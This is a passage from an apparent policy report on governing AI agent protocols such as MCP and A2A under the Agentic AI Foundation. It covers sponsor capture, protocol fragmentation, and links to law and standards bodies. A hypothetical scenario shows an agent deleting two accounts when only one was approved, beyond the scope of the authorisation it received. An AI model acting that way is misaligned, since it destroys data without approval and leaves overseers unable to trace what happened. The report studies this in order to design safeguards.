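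Yue and Nagle attribute the difference to what each company had at stake. A chip maker has to write code that connects PyTorch to its own chips, and Meta could have made that work worthless by dropping support for those chips. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A company that builds an app with PyTorch uses the same commands as everyone else, so it had less to fear from Meta.

The release of ChatGPT is a rival explanation, since it came soon after the donation and raised demand for AI chips. To test this, the researchers looked at TensorFlow, a similar project that Google kept under its own control, and found that chip makers did not increase their activity there relative to other companies. However, NVIDIA, the best-known chip maker, did not increase its contributions to PyTorch after the donation, though it had already been contributing for years.

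The Linux Foundation and GitHub fund Nagle's research lab. Yue and Nagle say that neither had a role in the study, and its finding of almost no net gain does little to promote donating software to a foundation.

Donating a project to a foundation can reduce one company's control while giving more influence to other companies that have money at stake. It did not bring in more ordinary users. If MCP follows the same pattern, companies that sell gateways or connectors will have more reason to contribute than a hospital that uses agents, let alone its patients.

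A sponsor can also keep practical control of a project after giving up formal control. In July 2024, nearly two years after Meta donated PyTorch, only Meta employees could give final approval to changes in its code. Yue and Nagle counted contributions and didn't examine who won disputes, so their study can't show whether Meta used that power against anyone.

### One company per project: OpenStack

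A foundation can have hundreds of members while each of its projects depends on a single company. OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud services, had contributions from 490 companies between its launch and August 2018. *Commercial Participation in OpenStack* (Zhang, He and Zhou, 2022) found that company employees made about 90% of the code changes in a typical version. In each version, in roughly 70% of projects, one company made more than half of the changes, which the study counted as domination.

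More than half of the companies that joined in a given version later withdrew, and some projects became inactive as a result. For example, Quark, a networking project that Rackspace had launched, became inactive after the company withdrew. The number of companies contributing to a version fell from 222 in the 14th to 86 in the 24th.

Domination by one company seems to discourage others. In a small survey by Zhang and colleagues, 18 of 34 developers thought it was associated with fewer other companies taking part. One explained that minor players worry about being "free labor to the main sponsor".

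*Corporate dominance in open source ecosystems* (Zhang, Stol and colleagues, 2022) found that over 73% of OpenStack's code repositories were dominated by a company, and that dominated projects were less likely to survive. Domination may not be the cause. One pattern the researchers identified, "last remaining", suggests that a company can come to dominate a failing project because everyone else has left.

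The OpenStack figures are a reason not to judge the AAIF by its 305 members. A better check would be to measure the share of changes to each of its ten projects that comes from the largest contributor's employer. Anyone could do this because the code histories are public. Zhang, He and Zhou suggest that a community should step in when this share reaches 50%. For MCP, it would make sense to count changes to the specification separately from changes to the software kits, because a company could write most of the specification while contributing little code.

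A high share would still not prove capture. In OpenStack, the main danger was that a project would be left with no maintainers. An abandoned safeguard is a safety problem, but a different one from a safeguard that a sponsor deliberately weakened.

### Concentration in the IETF

The IETF has far more open rules than the AAIF, yet the most influential 10% of its contributors wrote 32% to 42% of draft standards in the 2010s. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan et al.) mapped influence through public emails and shared authorship. The top 10% sent almost 44% of the emails and came from a fairly small group of organisations, although influence became somewhat less concentrated over time.

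Code contributions to OpenStack were more concentrated. Osborne cites a finding that around 10% of its companies made 80% of the code changes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on people and the other on companies.

Some concentration is normal in technical work, since few people have the expertise and even fewer have an employer who will pay for their time. These figures suggest that opening the AAIF's board to more members would not by itself spread influence widely, but they don't show whose proposals succeeded or whether anyone lost out.

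### Istio: keeping the name

Google and IBM launched Istio, a system for managing traffic between programs that run on Kubernetes. Google published the code but kept the trademarks. IBM expected Google to give Istio to the CNCF, but *Open and neutral* (Suchter, 2020) announced that Google would transfer the trademarks to a new organisation, the Open Usage Commons.

DevClass's *Istio will follow Knative to Cloud Native Computing Foundation* calls this organisation "Google-flavored" and notes that it took over the trademark but no other role in Istio. IBM complained that the arrangement fell short of the open governance it expected, according to *Google Roils Open Source Community*. In 2022 Istio applied to join the CNCF, and its trademarks were to move to the Linux Foundation. TechTarget's *IT pros hail Google's Istio service mesh donation to CNCF* describes the period between the trademark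 transfer and the application as an "ill-fated experiment".

Google's conduct fits part of the definition of capture. It kept control of a project valuable to its cloud business, and a workable alternative existed. DevClass suggests that Google may have feared losing a commercial advantage. But the visible loser was IBM, a competitor with its own commercial reasons for wanting the project under neutral control. The code stayed free, and nobody seems to have shown that ordinary users suffered.

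The case also shows the limits of relying on rivalry between sponsors to protect everyone else. IBM had a reason to object publicly because Google's control threatened its business. If all agent makers would rather avoid a duty to report incidents, none has a similar reason to object when a foundation fails to create one.

### Four earlier technologies

Gamba and colleagues instead look for capture by asking whether people affected by a technical decision can still challenge it. They compare four earlier technologies that, like AI agents, were supposed to act on a user's behalf.

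Volunteers maintained EasyList, a public list of what ad blockers should block, and anyone who disagreed with it could copy it and make their own. In 2017 an industry group that Google had helped found published standards for acceptable advertising, which Google's Chrome browser later enforced. Neither consumers nor the EasyList volunteers were formally represented in the group. Chrome then redesigned its extension interface in a way that limited what blockers could do, but the blocker uBlock Origin still works fully on Firefox, which kept the older interface.

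Volunteers also ran the early blocklists of spam senders, and people argued about the entries in public. Later, large email providers trained filters on private data, and an industry forum with restricted membership took over much of the coordination. Users' inboxes improved a great deal, but small senders now often can't find out why their mail is blocked or contest the decision.

Laws requiring financial advisers to look after their clients already applied to automated investment advisers. But audits between 2018 and 2020 found that clients' answers to some questions had no effect on the result. Companies could meet the formal requirements while favouring their own products through default settings.

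Platforms such as YouTube controlled the data, software and goals of their recommendation systems from the start, and outsiders never had a working alternative to defend.

Gamba and colleagues conclude that organised challenge needs three conditions:

1. Public observability: outsiders can get the information they need without the company's cooperation.
2. Independent infrastructure: they can act on that information with software the company doesn't control.
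3. Governance that sustains contestation: they have a formal way to challenge a decision.

The spam case shows that good results for users don't settle whether sponsors have captured a foundation. As people's inboxes improved, they lost the means to contest how filters worked. If a provider later made its filters worse, no volunteer network like the old ones would be ready to replace them. The researchers don't claim that better filtering required this loss, and they leave the question of cause open.

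The choice of cases leaves out some that might have turned out differently. For example, browser makers used their control over warnings to push slow-moving websites to adopt encryption. This made web traffic safer, and it relied on the same kind of power that weakened ad blockers. Control by a few companies is therefore a reason to look closely at each decision, but it doesn't prove that the decision will be bad.

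### Two readings of the AAIF

Gamba and colleagues apply their conditions to the AAIF and see a pattern like the one in advertising. MCP partly meets the first condition because the project publishes its technical discussions. But the AAIF has no comparable duty to publish its decisions on budget and membership, and usually only the company that runs an agent can read the agent's tool calls. On infrastructure, anyone can run their own MCP software, but most people use agents hosted by a company that decides which servers those agents may reach.

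Governance is the weakest of the three. Anyone can comment on a proposal, but users and public-interest groups have no formal standing, and nobody can appeal a decision on the grounds that it harms users. Gamba and colleagues want the AAIF to give these groups standing and allow such appeals. They also suggest a legal duty to users, like the one investment advisers have to their clients, which would give injured users grounds for a challenge.

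There may be little time to check for capture by sponsors. EasyList ran for five years before the first industry scheme for acceptable ads, and volunteer blocklists ran for eight years before the industry forum. MCP had a foundation, a board and a fixed process within about two years, without first having a period of community control. But the specification is still young, and developers have not yet built everything around its current design choices.

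MCP's maintainers decide on proposals to change it, and they hold their roles as individuals, so the claim that membership tier decides the outcome goes too far. But all of MCP's leaders worked for platinum member companies when Bucknall and colleagues checked. Sponsors may therefore have much the same influence through employment as they would if their fees bought votes on proposals.

Bucknall and colleagues describe largely the same structure but draw a more cautious conclusion. They explain how MCP's leaders could abuse their position, for example by favouring their employers' models, blocking features that would help a competitor or refusing a security measure that an employer disliked. They do not claim that anyone has done so.

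The evidence supports this narrower conclusion. Four histories can't establish that agents will follow the same path, and Gamba and colleagues say their section on agents is about events that haven't happened yet. Their conditions are still useful as a yearly checklist. If the AAIF stopped publishing technical discussions, for instance, or if hosted agents stopped accepting outside servers, outsiders would have less chance of noticing or countering capture.

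The three conditions also do not always protect what safety requires. Gamba and colleagues focus on users' power and accept that increasing it is sometimes dangerous, as when someone wants help planning an attack. Users with a stronger voice in the process could demand fewer approval prompts. The people an agent might harm, such as the recipient of a false message, are often not its users.

### Input, throughput and output

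Political scientists have a way to separate these complaints. Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in writing about the European Union, and Vivien Schmidt later added one between them. Bucknall and colleagues apply all three to agent protocols:

- Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected have a say.
- Throughput legitimacy depends on how the body reaches its decisions: whether outsiders can follow the process and hold someone to account.
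- Output legitimacy depends on whether the results serve those people.

A rule might require servers to check for approval before deleting data. If only employees of platinum companies discussed the rule, its input legitimacy would be low. If they published their reasons but nobody could appeal the decision, its throughput legitimacy would be mixed. If the rule prevented many harmful deletions, its output legitimacy would be high.

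Bucknall and colleagues find that MCP's openness to contributions may raise its input legitimacy, while the AAIF's limits on seats may lower it. Public development helps throughput legitimacy, but the lack of ways to hold leaders accountable weakens it. They don't assess output legitimacy, which would require evidence on whether MCP's rules have reduced harm. The conformance tests don't measure that.

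Bucknall and colleagues cite Schmidt's argument that a poor process can undermine trust in good results. This matters even to someone who cares only about safety and might be content with good output from a small group of experts. A server operator who suspects that a new security rule is meant to shut out a competitor may be slow to adopt it, even if the rule is sound.

### Companies in formal bodies

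Defenders of the foundation route can reply that companies also dominate bodies with official standing. Delegates to ISO's committees on OSI defended their employers' products. Public regulators can give way to industry too. Gamba and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed extending its conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms behind automated advice, then withdrew the proposal in 2025 after industry opposition.

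Moving agent standards to a formal body would not necessarily remove company influence. Large companies can afford to send people to years of meetings wherever they are held, and they often employ the engineers who understand the subject best.

The losing side has different options afterward. The SEC has to accept public comments on its proposals, public-interest groups can have legal standing, and courts can review its decisions. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that companies can still capture such a regulator, but argue that these procedures make capture harder and keep the underlying choice visible. A formal standards committee may not offer all of these protections, so its official status alone is weak evidence of how well it resists its largest participants.

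The AAIF could adopt some of the same procedures without becoming a formal body. For example, it could publish the reasons for board decisions or let an affected group ask for an independent review of a rejected safeguard.

### Testing MCP's own decisions

Several decisions described earlier could be evidence for or against capture. On closer inspection, most of them prove little either way:

| Decision | What fits capture | What doesn't |
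|---|---|---|
| Approval of tool calls remains only a recommendation | Makers of agent applications avoid a cost, and outsiders bear more risk | "Sensitive" calls are hard to define, and some agents run without a user present |
| The official kits still start local servers without checking the command | Anthropic defended a design it had created | The duty falls on application makers, who include Anthropic and other sponsors |
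| Only lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules | It protects the people in charge | It may prevent instability while the project grows |
| Applications must record which login service issued a credential | Sponsors' own customers benefit | Sponsors that make applications have to do extra work |
| The AAIF admitted projects from Google and Alibaba | More projects make the foundation more valuable to its sponsors | The companies with a veto let in competitors' work |

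The approval recommendation looks most like capture, because employees of the companies that save money helped write the rule, while the harm can fall on people who had no say in it. But Anthropic published that wording while it still owned MCP, and the maintainers may never have had to vote on a stricter version. To learn more, a researcher would have to read the failed proposals and the reasons the maintainers gave.

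No decision in the table clearly required the platinum companies to give up much for the benefit of outsiders. The credential rule comes closest, but it also protects the companies' own users and is easy to comply with. The lack of such a decision is weak evidence of capture, because the need for one may not have come up in the project's first year at the foundation.

### Where sponsors' interests and safety meet

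Sponsors have good commercial reasons to support some safeguards, so the AAIF can produce useful standards even if its members act only in their own interest. The harder cases are safeguards that mostly protect people who aren't the sponsors' customers.

| Safeguard | Why a sponsor would support it | Why a sponsor might resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Large customers won't connect agents to private data without it | It takes more work to set up |
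| Logs kept by the customer | Customers need to find mistakes and pass audits | Storage and privacy costs |
| Records open to outsiders | They can clear a company of blame | They can also become evidence against it |
| Incident reporting | It warns everyone about shared flaws | It brings complaints, bad publicity and legal claims |
| Limits on autonomy | Fewer expensive mistakes | An agent that stops to ask is less convenient and harder to sell |

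The Linux Foundation's current projects fit this division. They cover permissions and containment well, but none covers incident reporting. A simpler explanation for the gap could be that engineers know how to build access controls, while a reporting channel needs staff to read the reports and an agreement on what counts as an incident.

Sponsors don't all want the same thing. A bank that uses agents may want records that a supplier can't alter, because the bank has to answer to its customers when something goes wrong. Intel and AMD helped develop TRACE, the format for signed records, and both sell processors that can produce such records. It would help anyone promoting a safeguard that benefits outsiders to find a company that could make money from it.

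Companies also sometimes act against their immediate interest, as when Anthropic published embarrassing accounts of what Claude had done on real websites. But Anthropic investigated its own model and decided what to include. A shared standard for incident reports would matter most for companies that would rather not publish anything.

A proposal for such a standard would be a much better test of the AAIF than another improvement to login security, because it would burden several platinum members and mostly benefit other people. If the Technical Committee found a technical fault and later accepted a corrected version, that would be good evidence against capture. Suspicion of capture would be much harder to dismiss if the committee rejected one workable version after another, or if a company used its veto without explaining why.

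## Checking for fragmentation

If MCP's maintainers reject a safeguard, its author can take it to another protocol or start a new one. Agents may then have two incompatible ways to record the same approval. A field is fragmented when it is divided among incompatible specifications for the same job. A long list of agent protocols doesn't prove fragmentation, because many of them do different jobs.

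### How to tell rivals from complements

Two specifications fragment a field when all of these are true:

- They carry the same messages. Both let a program make the same kind of request, such as handing a task to another agent.
- They have the same users. A company has to choose between them or pay to support both.
- Nothing translates between them. A program that supports only one can't work with a program that supports only the other.

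MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A) mostly carry different messages. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that urgently needs ingredients. The agent uses MCP to read the restaurant's stock system, which is a tool with fixed inputs and outputs. It uses A2A to deal with suppliers' agents, which may work on the order for a while, ask questions and suggest a substitute.

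The boundary between MCP and A2A isn't strict, because an agent can also offer its services as an MCP tool. Jones and Blount accept that this suits simple requests. A company could therefore send the same job to another agent through either protocol, and an approval rule only in MCP would miss jobs sent through A2A.

### ACP, A2A and ANP

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) was a rival to A2A. IBM released it in March 2025, a month before Google released A2A, and both were meant to let agents from different makers work together. In August 2025, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) announced that ACP would merge into A2A. IBM's team wound down development of ACP, published a migration guide and offered an adapter that makes existing agents work with A2A. Blair, who had led ACP at IBM, joined A2A's steering committee.

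The merger probably succeeded because it came early. ACP was five months old, the Linux Foundation already hosted both protocols, and IBM got a say in the one that survived. A merger between two protocols with thousands of users each would be much harder.

The abbreviation "ACP" still causes confusion because it can also mean the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, or the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. Counting protocols by their initials could easily give the wrong number.

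A2A's move to the AAIF in August 2026 put it under the same foundation as MCP but didn't combine the two protocols. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) quotes Mazin Gilbert, the AAIF's executive director, as saying that companies "don't want just one protocol". The maintainers of both protocols now have a shared place to sort out overlaps, though nothing requires them to do so.

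The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is closer to being a rival of A2A today. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes its three layers, which handle identity and encryption, agreement between agents on how to communicate, and the messages themselves. ANP gives each agent a decentralised identifier, a name whose owner can prove control of it with a cryptographic key. A2A relies more on ordinary web logins. The two protocols also describe agents in different formats, with no standard way to convert between them. How much this matters depends on how many companies use ANP. The cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft support A2A, but evidence of comparable support for ANP is hard to find.

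### Fifteen ways to find an agent

Overlap is greater in discovery, the process by which an agent finds a tool or another agent and learns how to use it. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at Ericsson, compares 15 mechanisms. It divides discovery into five parts: finding candidates, naming them, describing them, establishing trust and interacting. Most mechanisms cover only some of these parts, so the 15 aren't all rivals. One is a website for people to browse, one is an academic project, and one is an expired draft. But the survey leaves out the Agent Name Service, which also helps agents find and identify each other.

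Fragmentation is clearest in description formats. A2A, MCP, ANP and the AGNTCY agent directory each have their own, and Jimenez and colleagues found no common format or mapping between them. Some smaller differences are still enough to break a connection. Four proposals use the internet's domain name system to locate agents, but they differ in the type of record they use and in whether its label is "_agents" or "_agent".

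Formal coordination has been slow. Hayes reports that the IETF declined in July 2026 to set up a working group on agent discovery. The mobile phone industry's standards body, 3GPP, is studying its own scheme for 6G networks, with a target date of 2027. That scheme does not yet connect to A2A or MCP.

AI Catalog is a file format meant to connect separate standards by listing MCP servers, A2A agents and other tools together. AGNTCY (2026) has described using it as an index over its own directory. Under a related specification, Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), companies are meant to publish such a file at a fixed address on their websites. Nine weeks after the draft came out, API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) checked 37,751 reachable domains and found only nine companies with a file, and none of the files was fully correct. Only two of the 11 organisations that wrote the specification had published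 one. Two companies failed the official test because they used an identifier format that was part of the specification until recently.

Identity has a similar problem. According to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026), the big cloud companies' agent identity systems are proprietary, and nobody has settled how an agent registered on one platform can prove its identity on another. This matters for oversight because someone harmed by an agent may have an identifier that means nothing outside the system that issued it.

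### Payment protocols

Trade press often presents payment protocols as a contest. VentureBeat writes that the industry still has to decide which standard to back. But a purchase involves several jobs, and the Agentic AI Foundation sorts the main specifications by job:

| Job | Specifications | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping with a merchant | Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), from Google and Shopify; Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe | Rivals in part |
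| Recognising an agent on an ordinary website | Web Bot Auth, led by Cloudflare; Trusted Agent Protocol, from Visa and Cloudflare | Visa's protocol builds on Web Bot Auth |
| Proving what the user approved | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google; Verifiable Intent, from Mastercard and Google | Companions |
| Giving the agent a limited substitute for a card number | Separate systems from Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and American Express | Rivals, with no open standard |
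| Paying for small digital services | x402, from Coinbase; Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo | Rivals |

UCP and AP2 complement each other. UCP organises the checkout, and AP2 adds proof that the user agreed to it. UCP and x402 mostly serve different purchases, though Vaughn contrasts them as two "irreconcilable visions" of how agents should pay. A shopper's agent can use UCP to buy shoes by card, while x402 suits a program that pays another program a fraction of a cent in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency.

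OpenAI and Stripe's protocol has overlapped less with UCP since March 2026, when OpenAI narrowed it from checkout inside ChatGPT to helping users find products. Fragmentation is worst among the substitutes for card numbers, since each works only on its own company's network. A shop that wants to accept any card from an agent has to support every substitute.

### An approval lost on the way

Even complementary protocols can lose information where they meet. Suppose an online shop wants to delete a former customer's account, and another company stores its customer data:

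1. An employee approves the deletion of one account. The shop's agent application logs the approval, the account and the time.
2. The shop's agent sends the job over A2A to the storage company's agent. It can mention the approval in the message, but this is only a claim.
3. The storage company's agent finds two accounts with similar names and decides to delete both. It calls a deletion tool on an MCP server, using its own login token.
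4. The server finds the token valid and deletes both accounts. Its log names the storage company's agent as the caller.
5. The storage company's agent tells the shop's agent that the job is done.

The shop's log shows approval for one deletion, and the server's log shows two deletions with no approval. The shop's agent couldn't see the mistake because under A2A the other agent's internal steps stay private. An MCP rule that servers must ask for confirmation might not have helped, since the question would have gone to the storage company's agent rather than the employee.

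*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that MCP authorisation covers only a single server, and that MCP defines neither an audit trail across a chain of agents nor a ready way to withdraw permission along the chain. A2A has optional extensions. One of the four official examples is for traceability, but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) finds that none of the four addresses governance. The two companies could link their logs by passing on the same trace identifier, but only if every program in the chain kept it. That would help an investigator afterwards but wouldn't stop the second deletion.

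Payments have a better solution in AP2, which records the user's limits in a signed mandate and uses a second mandate to tie that approval to the final purchase. AP2 works as an extension to A2A, MCP and UCP, so the same proof can be used in all three. Deletions have no widely used equivalent. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), which tested how permission passes along a chain of A2A agents, recommends that the recipient be able to verify where the authority came from and that each step explicitly narrow it. It cites at least four proposals for carrying such proof. *AIP* (2026) proposes a single method for MCP and A2A. If companies adopt different proposals, the solution will be fragmented too.

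### Division by country

Governments could also fragment the standards. Bucknall and colleagues report that the ITU has started developing standards for AI agents, as has the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. NIST's programme on agent standards aims partly to secure "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". These efforts won't necessarily produce conflicting standards, since a national standard can adopt an existing protocol and add rules to it.

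Chinese companies have so far supported the shared protocols. Alibaba gave OpenSandbox to the AAIF, and Ant Group joined as a gold member in October 2026 and promised to share its experience with communication between agents. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Tencent is also using A2A to connect WeChat to phone assistants, so users can send messages and start calls. The AAIF's community met in Shanghai in July and September, ahead of a conference in China.

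Huawei and Tencent use A2A, which is stronger evidence against a split than foundation membership, because a company can join one and still build on something else. But all eight platinum members of the AAIF are American. Chinese gold members have at most a share of one board seat, so they have a reason to keep a domestic alternative available. A split might also appear first in the rules around a protocol. Two countries could both use A2A but require different proof of identity or different records, and an agent that satisfied one country's rules might fail the other's.

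### Old versions and optional parts

A single standard can also fragment, for example through optional extensions. Five extensions allow 32 combinations, so two products can both follow MCP and still have no safeguard in common. A2A lets an agent mark an extension as required, which prevents mismatches from going unnoticed but also excludes anyone without it.

Old versions also cause fragmentation. MCP's July 2026 release removed the opening exchange in which the application and server agreed on a version, so an application that supports only the new version can't connect to a server that supports only the old ones. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reported that suppliers had announced support and shipped working products "within days". Updating servers already in use has taken much longer.

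The best measurement comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. They drew 1,000 random internet servers from MCP's official registry and sent each one a request in the new style and another in the old style. They did this on 24 October and again on 24 November:

| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
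| Both | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Among servers whose version was visible, the share that supported only the old protocol fell from 79.7% to 72.9%. Part of this drop came from old servers going offline, including 46 at a single hosting address. Among the 540 servers whose version was visible in both months, the share fell from 78.1% to 73.1%.

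Few servers clearly upgraded. Of the 422 that showed only the old protocol in October, 27 showed both the old and new protocols in November, and 16 of those were under one domain. Seventeen of the 27 had required a login for the new-style request in October, so they may have supported it already. Excluding all servers that had required a login for that request, 10 of 386 (2.6%) showed both protocols in November. None of the 422 dropped the old protocol.

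The old protocol itself has several versions. In November, 523 servers answered the old-style request, and 185 of them reported a version from before November 2025. Seventeen of these were still on the original version from November 2024, which predates MCP's authorisation rules.

These figures count servers, not traffic. A few popular servers account for most installations, so the share of tool calls that use the new version could be much higher. The servers that required a login may also be better maintained than the rest.

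For now this creates extra work more than it divides the ecosystem, because an application can support both protocols. Wang and colleagues advise developers who want to reach most servers to keep the old one, and MCP has no date for retiring it. But keeping it weakens new safeguards. If MCP added a strict approval rule, an application that fell back to an older version would connect without it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit continued support for outdated versions, for example by presenting a server as supporting only an old one.

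### Copying the code

The usual remedy for a badly run open-source project is a fork, in which developers copy the code and continue it under another name. Foundations have made forking easier. In August 2023 HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services, to stop competitors from selling products based on it. The next month the Linux Foundation took in a copy called OpenTofu. In March 2024 Redis, a database company, made a similar change. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a copy called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

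Both copies gave users a working alternative almost at once, and the threat of losing users may have influenced the original companies. Redis added an open-source licence again in May 2025. But the two versions of each program have since developed separately, so features written for one may not work in the other. OpenTofu also had to build its own registry of add-ons because HashiCorp restricted the existing one to Terraform users.

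Forking MCP would be harder than forking Redis. A company can replace Redis with its fork, Valkey, on its own machines without asking customers to change anything, but a version of MCP that required proof of approval would be useful only if both the application and the server switched to it. The fork would also need a new name and new backers, and many of the likely backers already sponsor the AAIF.

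The motive to copy and separately maintain MCP would also be weaker. HashiCorp's and Redis's license changes threatened the businesses of large companies, so those companies had good reason to pay programmers to maintain a copy. Rejecting an approval rule would mostly leave outsiders at greater risk, and they lack the programmers and servers to maintain one. In both earlier cases, the Linux Foundation also gave users an alternative to software controlled by a company. MCP already belongs to a foundation, so its critics would have to find a different host or persuade the Linux Foundation to support a rival to its own project.

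A stricter profile of MCP is more realistic. A profile makes some of a standard's optional features mandatory for a particular purpose. A group of hospitals or banks could publish one and buy only products that follow it. Those products would still connect to ordinary MCP software for tasks the profile allows.

### Is some rivalry useful?

Competing standards let people compare designs before everyone depends on one. TCP/IP proved itself in use while governments were backing OSI. The Agentic AI Foundation says of payment standards that it is "too early, and not especially useful, to crown winners", and it considers the present overlap useful because companies are testing the designs on real merchants and payment networks. A single standard's mistakes also spread widely, as MCP's flawed method of registering applications did. If one standard's maintainers reject a safeguard, people can propose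 it to a rival.

The case for a single standard is strongest for safeguards that other people have to recognise, such as identifiers and approval records. Rival protocols can also attract developers by requiring less of them, so a company that dislikes approval checks could choose the protocol with the fewest. Each additional protocol needs its own security testing. The AAIF cites July 2026 research that found 33 flaws in the protocols of three agent shopping platforms. The attacks worked regardless of which AI model the platform used.

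The balance therefore differs by function. A company can limit permissions and isolate its agents whichever protocol they use, so having several protocols does little harm for these functions. For identity, approvals and incident reports, it would make sense to agree on one record format that rival protocols can all carry, as A2A and MCP can both carry AP2's mandates. As with connectors for tools, a shared format would spare developers from writing a translator for every pair of protocols. Whoever controlled the format would influence every protocol that carried it, so the charter of its host would need at least as much scrutiny as the AAIF's.

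## Connecting the standard to law and formal bodies

No government requires agents to use MCP or A2A. A foundation's specification can still gain legal force, usually by one of four routes:

- A formal body adopts it. ISO, for example, can publish a foundation's text as an international standard. Companies don't have to follow ISO standards, but governments can easily cite them in laws and contracts.
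- A government buys only products that follow it. Suppliers who want the contracts have to comply, and they often sell the same product to everyone else.
- A law accepts it as evidence of compliance. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company sued over a data breach a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to one of several frameworks. One of them, the CIS Controls, comes from a nonprofit.
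- A law places duties on the foundation itself, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does.

How a project makes decisions affects which routes to legal and formal recognition are open to it. Since 1996, US law has directed federal agencies to prefer "voluntary consensus standards" to standards of their own. The White House budget office's Circular A-119 defines these by openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. MCP would have difficulty qualifying because nobody can appeal a lead maintainer's veto. Agencies may also use other standards, but an appeals process would make MCP easier for them to cite. This gives the AAIF's members a commercial reason to want one. The EU applies a similar test before it approves a consortium's specification for public purchasing.

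### SPDX: from licence lists to federal purchasing

SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for listing a program's components, has been through most of this process. Such a list is called a software bill of materials, or SBOM. Companies began work on SPDX in 2010, mainly to tell customers which open-source licences applied to a product. If researchers find a flaw in one version of a logging library, a hospital with SBOMs can search them for that version instead of asking every supplier.

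The US government took a strong interest after the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to software that federal agencies used. Events then moved quickly:

1. In May 2021 an executive order called for suppliers to give purchasers an SBOM, and told the Commerce Department to define what one must contain.
2. In July a Commerce agency published *The Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials*. It set out seven required fields, including each component's supplier, name and version, and named three suitable formats: SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags.
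3. In August ISO published SPDX as ISO/IEC 5962:2021. The Joint Development Foundation, the Linux Foundation affiliate that also houses C2PA, had submitted it through a fast track on which national bodies vote on a finished text instead of drafting one.
4. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies that they could demand SBOMs from suppliers, in one of the three formats.
5. In January 2026 the office withdrew that memo and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

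The July guidance came out before the ISO standard, so SPDX didn't need ISO's approval to get official recognition. Companies had already been using the format for a decade when the government needed one, which probably mattered more.

The government decided what suppliers should disclose, and the foundation supplied one format for disclosing it. The government named three formats, including CycloneDX from OWASP, which left room for competition. Companies are likely to resist a rule that a server must refuse an unapproved deletion more than they resist SBOMs, because the rule changes what a product does, while an SBOM only describes it.

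SPDX also shows that a formal standard can fall behind the specification it adopts. When version 3.0 came out in April 2024, with new fields for AI models and datasets, the ISO standard still described version 2.2.1. MCP went through five versions in its first 20 months, so an ISO edition of the whole protocol would soon be out of date. A small, stable part, such as a record of human approval, would suit ISO better.

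### NIST and agent identity

NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme on agents in February 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines to support "industry-led standardization", work on barriers to shared protocols, and research on agent identity. The National Science Foundation contributes by funding the development and security of open-source software, including agent protocols. The initiative therefore relies openly on work by companies and foundations.

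Its most concrete part is a project on identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, list the standards they are considering, starting with MCP. Another is SPIFFE, a CNCF project that gives running programs cryptographic identities. They also ask:

- how an agent can prove that it has authority for a specific action
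- how to tie an agent's identity to a person's, so that human approvals mean something
- how to keep tamper-proof logs that lead back to a human authorisation.

Foundations have left much of this work unfinished. The project that Booth and colleagues describe covers agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it reaches. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so it won't initially help someone who receives a false message from a stranger's agent. The team plans to produce a practice guide with an example system built from commercial products. It also wants to pass what it learns to the people who write standards, which could provide another way to add an approval record to MCP.

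*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses "from across industry". NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, has released a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which still lists a draft project description as a future step.

A separate NIST request for advice on agent security also drew many companies. Anyone could comment, but companies with something to sell had the strongest reason to. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) names Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation among those who want agents to have verifiable identities. GoDaddy proposed the Agent Name Service, which its own staff had helped design. The OpenID Foundation, an industry group for login standards, wanted NIST to point to emerging standards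 instead of issuing prescriptive mandates, according to its *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026).

NIST is also wary of relying on approval prompts. Its *Back to the Future* warns that too many requests cause "consent fatigue", and that someone could misuse elicitation, MCP's way of putting questions to a user, to ask for passwords. It mentions letting people approve a plan before the agent starts, like a pilot's flight plan, as one alternative. Anyone writing a strict approval rule for MCP would have to address this objection, perhaps by requiring approval only for actions that nobody can undo.

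### US incident guidance, the Accord and Congress

US agencies have done more than the AAIF on incident reporting. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (The full title refers to "super intelligence", the federal government's name for AI since September.) The practices include monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity, keeping evidence, contacting affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public.

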